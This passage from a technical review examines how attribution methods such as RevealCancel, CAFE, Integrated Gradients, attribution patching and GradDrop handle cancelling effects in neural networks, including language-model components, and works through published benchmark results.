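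The objection applies less directly to the cancellation benchmarks than to real data. The benchmarks' generators draw each feature and its canceller independently, so the two share no noise for the canceller to remove. The canceller is also associated with the output, because turning it on removes one of the ten terms, which makes the output vary less but leaves its average unchanged (our calculation). A nonzero score for the canceller is therefore compatible with Haufe and colleagues' criterion. In medical data, where measurements are often correlated, a method that did well on these benchmarks could still give high scores to suppressor variables.

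In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for sufficiently flexible models, scores from methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model responds to changes near an input. This result applies when a user relies on the scores alone, without further assumptions about the model. They recommend defining the task before choosing a method, and suggest running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer the specific question.

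In the cancellation test, a user who knows which canceller belongs to which feature can reproduce all 20 correct scores for a test point with 21 runs of the model: one on the original input, ten with a single canceller reset, and ten with a canceller and its feature both reset. Sampling 25 orders of 20 inputs would take about 500 runs and still give only half of each suppressed effect (our calculation). In practice, the user seldom knows the pairs in advance, and an attribution method that shows conflicts could help find them.

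## Cancellation in trained networks

In a network trained on real data, nobody knows in advance which inputs cancel each other, so researchers judge attribution methods mostly by whether the scores predict how altering the inputs changes the output.

### The DeepLIFT experiments of 2017

Shrikumar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they introduced the RevealCancel rule. They trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). Over 1,000 images, they measured how far this shifted the network's log-odds from the original digit towards the target.

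RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other methods that pass scores backwards. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that functions that level off cause few problems on MNIST. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. This comparison is the most relevant to cancellation because the two rules differ only in how they treat positive and negative contributions at nonlinear units.

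Erasing many pixels together can also expose cancellation that the slopes don't show, because setting a group of pixels to their reference value of zero can switch on units that the group had kept off. But the test uses the scores only to choose and rank pixels, so a method could do well on it even if it got the size of every cancellation wrong.

The second experiment used simulated DNA, so Shrikumar and colleagues knew which parts of each sequence mattered. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of a motif, a short pattern that a particular protein binds to. A quarter of the sequences contained motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, a quarter had only GATA1 motifs, a quarter had only TAL1 motifs, and the rest had neither. They trained one network to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1 motifs, whether it contained TAL1 motifs, and whether it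 contained both.

Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the "both" output in sequences that contained both motifs. That output resembles the minimum of two inputs, since neither motif should be enough without the other. For a minimum, these methods give all the credit to the smaller input, so they may have missed TAL1 where its signal was stronger.

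Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines the evidence for the two motifs, corrected these misses. Using it in every layer added noise, which is why Rescale is preferred in the convolutional layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes, also missed no strong TAL1 matches, but it wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 output. A low number of misses is therefore not enough to show that a method handles cancellation well.

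### How common conflicts are

Dejl and colleagues estimated how often conflicts occur by running trained networks on their test data and counting the inactive neurons with non-zero inputs. This share averaged 49% in multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers), ranging from 31% for a model of deaths after intensive care to 80% for a model of credit risk. In FT-Transformers it averaged 30%, ranging from 24% to 37%.

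The paper describes the 49% as neurons with conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect, but this figure is only a rough estimate of how many neurons have such conflicts. An inactive neuron has a conflict only if something pushes its pre-activation up. For example, ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is inactive at (1, 1) and has non-zero inputs, but both inputs push it down, so there is no conflict. Such cases should be rare in wide layers. If a neuron receives ten contributions with random signs and has no bias, only about one inactive neuron in 500 has no positive contribution (our calculation).

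The lack of a comparison with untrained networks is a bigger problem. In a ReLU network whose weights are random and symmetric around zero, each pre-activation is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half the neurons are off for any given input (our calculation). An average of 49% is therefore not evidence that training creates conflicts.

The count also doesn't reflect the size of a conflict. A neuron that receives +0.01 and −5 counts as much as one that receives +4.9 and −5. Both count fully even if the next layer gives them weights near zero. The count leaves out conflicts between active paths, such as the two paths of the larger input in the minimum. For GELU units, which the FT-Transformers use, the count also depends on how "inactive" is defined, because these units rarely output exactly zero. A better measure would weight each neuron by how much the model's output would change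 if the neuron's suppressed inputs took effect.

### Infidelity on seven datasets

To test whether scores that include conflicts describe trained networks better, Dejl and colleagues used a measure called infidelity. It has three steps:

1. Change the input at random.
2. Predict the change in the output from the scores, assuming that each input's effect is proportional to how far it moves.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual change, and average the squared error over many such changes.

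For example, if an input with a score of 2 moves a quarter of the way back to its reference value, the predicted fall in the output is 0.5 (our calculation). For small changes, Dejl and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to continuous inputs and resampled categorical inputs with 10% probability. They raised these values to 0.75 and 20% for large changes.

They also normalised the measure so that multiplying every score by the same constant does not change it. For the chest-pain unit, the scores (0.45, −0.45) and (0.9, −0.9) therefore have the same infidelity (our calculation), and the results cannot show which of the two sizes is correct.

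The table gives the infidelity on multilayer perceptrons for large changes. Lower values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 30.23 | 29.98 | 32.43 | 29.85 | 29.75 |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 36.30 | 31.80 | 38.45 | 30.23 | 29.84 |
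| Adult (income) | 51.93 | 51.96 | 51.85 | 51.84 | 51.84 |
| German (credit risk) | 0.052 | 0.097 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Titanic (survival) | 11.46 | 12.02 | 11.85 | 11.29 | 11.96 |
| MIMIC-IV (deaths after intensive care) | 4.88 | 4.82 | 5.04 | 4.50 | 4.97 |
| Covertype (forest type) | 1681.93 | 1589.68 | 1682.70 | 1661.20 | 1687.21 |

CAFE with c = 0.5 has its clearest advantage on HELOC, where its error is 17% below that of Integrated Gradients and 5% below that of Shapley value sampling. On Covertype, Shapley value sampling is best. Its error for small changes is 577.80, compared with 605.52 for CAFE with c = 0.5 and 618.00 for Integrated Gradients, but it took 16.3 seconds while CAFE took 1.5. The methods barely differ on Adult.

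Raising c from 0 to 0.5 changes only how CAFE treats cancelled effects, so comparing these two columns isolates the value of including conflicts. The error falls on every dataset except German, where it stays the same. It falls most on HELOC (21%), which also has the largest share of inactive neurons. But it falls second most on MIMIC-IV (11%), which has the smallest share (our calculation). The share of inactive neurons is therefore a poor predictor of how much a method gains from including conflicts.

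Raising c further to 1 increases the error on Titanic, MIMIC-IV and Covertype. Dejl and colleagues expected this, because conflicts in real data are more complex than in their synthetic data and the scores capture them with more noise. The chest-pain unit suggests another reason. Suppose a test resets either x₁ or x₂, equally often, and compares the effect with scores of (s, −s). The two squared errors add up to

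(0.9 − s)² + s²

This is 0.81 for both s = 0 and s = 0.9, but only 0.405 for s = 0.45 (our calculation). Full-size scores correctly predict the effect of resetting x₂, but they also predict that resetting x₁ would lower the output by 0.9, when it would change nothing. Normalisation would correct the size on a single unit, but in a larger network, scaling every score by one common factor to shrink the conflicts would also shrink the effects that did not cancel.

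On FT-Transformers, CAFE with c = 0.5 beat the methods of comparable speed on five of the seven datasets. Integrated Gradients did better on Adult, and Rescale did better on MIMIC-IV. CAFE's treatment of conflicts explains little of its advantage on these models. On German with large changes, its error is 1.31 with c = 0 and 1.30 with c = 0.5, compared with 1.45 for Integrated Gradients and 1.44 for Rescale. On MIMIC-IV with small changes, including conflicts raised CAFE's error from 5.78 with c = 0 to 6.06 with c = 0.5 and 6.25 with c = 1. Most of the improvement must come from some other part of CAFE, perhaps how it handles attention layers.

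Dejl and colleagues also measured how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. On the multilayer perceptrons, CAFE with c = 1 had the lowest or joint lowest value on every dataset. On HELOC, its value was 0.059, compared with 0.112 for Integrated Gradients and 0.194 for gradient × input. This agrees with the earlier near-cancellation example, where CAFE's scores jumped less as c increased. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate, and c = 1 did not have the lowest infidelity on most of these datasets.

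### A conflict in a model of patient deaths

Dejl and colleagues traced one conflict through two hidden neurons of a network trained on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 30 days.

- One neuron lowers the predicted risk. It responds more strongly to younger patients and to planned, non-urgent admissions.
- The other neuron raises the predicted risk. It responds to low blood oxygen, but higher age and a planned admission push it down.

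This makes clinical sense, because older people can have lower normal oxygen levels. In Dejl and colleagues' example patient, age and a planned admission together cancel the effect of low oxygen and keep the second neuron off. All the gradient-based methods except SmoothGrad therefore give low oxygen a score of zero. SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, so it can pick up an effect if some of the copies switch the neuron on.

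The patient's age also has two opposing effects. It weakens the neuron that lowers the risk and suppresses the neuron that raises it. CAFE with c = 1 shows both effects.

Sampling-based methods and RevealCancel show part of the suppressed oxygen effect. Dejl and colleagues use this example to show that RevealCancel underestimates conflicts, by their standard of the full effect, and therefore isn't locally conflict-aware. Such a result is expected from the rule's formulas. When a ReLU with no bias is off, RevealCancel credits its positive contributions with half of their total, as it does in the chest-pain unit (our calculation).

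The circuit is a simplified part of one network, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that training on real data can produce a hidden conflict that makes medical sense.

### Conflicts when the data change

CAFE's overall conflict score may also help diagnose why a model performs poorly on unfamiliar data. Dejl and colleagues trained a network on two features that always agreed, so that either was enough to predict the label. The conflict scores rose when they broke the link between the features, because the features now supported different answers, and fell when they removed one feature.

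Dejl and colleagues then trained an image classifier on pairs of digits, one above the other, in which both digits predicted the label. Replacing the bottom digit with a random digit or a picture of clothing reduced the network's highest output by similar amounts, so a low output alone would not distinguish the two problems. But only the random digit tended to increase conflicts among the network's internal features. They call this work exploratory, and both experiments use artificial shifts that they designed to produce or remove conflicts.

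### Components of language models

Researchers who study language models often attribute a behaviour to components inside the model, such as neurons and attention heads, instead of to the words of the prompt. The standard test, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. Each component needs a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B.

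Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component n and a measure L of the model's behaviour, the estimate is

(n on the second prompt − n on the first prompt) × ∂L/∂n

with the slope taken on the first prompt. Apart from its sign, this is gradient × input with the second prompt as the reference (our calculation).

There is less dispute about the correct score for a component than for an input, because a component's score estimates something measurable, the effect of patching that component alone. Completeness does not apply to component scores, because a component's effect often passes through later components, so adding up all the effects would count some of them more than once. Kramár and colleagues also ignore the sign of an effect, since they want to find the components with the largest effects.

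Cancellation causes errors here when a component's direct effect on the output opposes its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the slopes overstate the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the correct value (our calculation). The slopes are nearly right, unlike the zero slopes in the chest-pain unit, but the subtraction magnifies their small error. A researcher who then checks only the highest-ranked components could miss this one.

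Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the slopes through that layer each time. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, to correct for the component's own layer. Suppose the component above is in a 36-layer network and its indirect effect passes through just one layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 34 passes give 0.01 each. The final estimate is 1.34/35, or about 0.038 (our calculation). This is still below the true 0.1 but nearly four times the original estimate, so the component rises in the ranking.

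They tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, using one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. To check that cancellation had caused the misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three neurons they highlight, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

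The two high ratios are good evidence of cancellation. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, we calculate that the indirect effects cancelled 81% and 92% of the direct ones. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, although two of its indirect paths may have cancelled each other.

GradDrop is less useful when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation seldom affects the same component on all of them. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching in that case. Averaging can also cause cancellation if a component raises the output on some prompts and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens often, and they avoid it by taking the absolute values of their estimates before averaging.

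### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate itself. Attribution patching uses only the slope, and they add a term for how the slope changes as the component's activation changes:

corrected estimate = slope × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A multi-step version divides δ into equal parts and recalculates both terms at each step. They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives some of their results as the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task the model must complete a sentence with the right name, and in the fact task it must recall a fact.

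| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The correction nearly removes the error in some cases but leaves most of it on Gemma's fact task. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the change in activation is too large for the approximation to hold. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranks one attention head 27th when its true rank is 7th, because it underestimates the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves the head to 12th.

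Zhang and Wang study errors in general and do not test how many come from cancellation. They treat a high ratio of the correction's size to the original estimate's size as a warning that the estimate is unreliable. When opposing effects nearly cancel, the original estimate is small, so this ratio should often be high for the components that GradDrop aims to recover. Their comparison leaves out Kramár and colleagues' method, so it does not show which remedy works better.

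The chest-pain unit shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are components and we patch x₂ from 1 to 0, which has a true effect of +0.9. The ReLU is off at the starting point, so the slope and second derivative are both zero and the one-step correction gives 0. With five steps, the unit is off at the first point but on at the other four, and the estimate is 0.8 (our calculation). Patching moves one component at a time, so the path can leave the region where the unit is off, while the diagonal path that Integrated Gradients follows cannot.

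Zhang and Wang report that two other methods, RelP and EAP-GP, both from 2025, recover the components behind a behaviour more faithfully. Another method, Guided-AP, measures a few effects exactly and uses them to learn the errors in the remaining estimates and correct them.

A more accurate estimate does not help if the true effect of patching is close to zero. This can happen when later components compensate for the patched one, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their measure then gives the component little weight. Single ablation missed x₁ in the chest-pain unit because of the same limitation. The direct effect is easy to compute for every component and would reveal some of these cases, but it is zero for any component that affects the output only through other components, including every neuron at an earlier position in the prompt.
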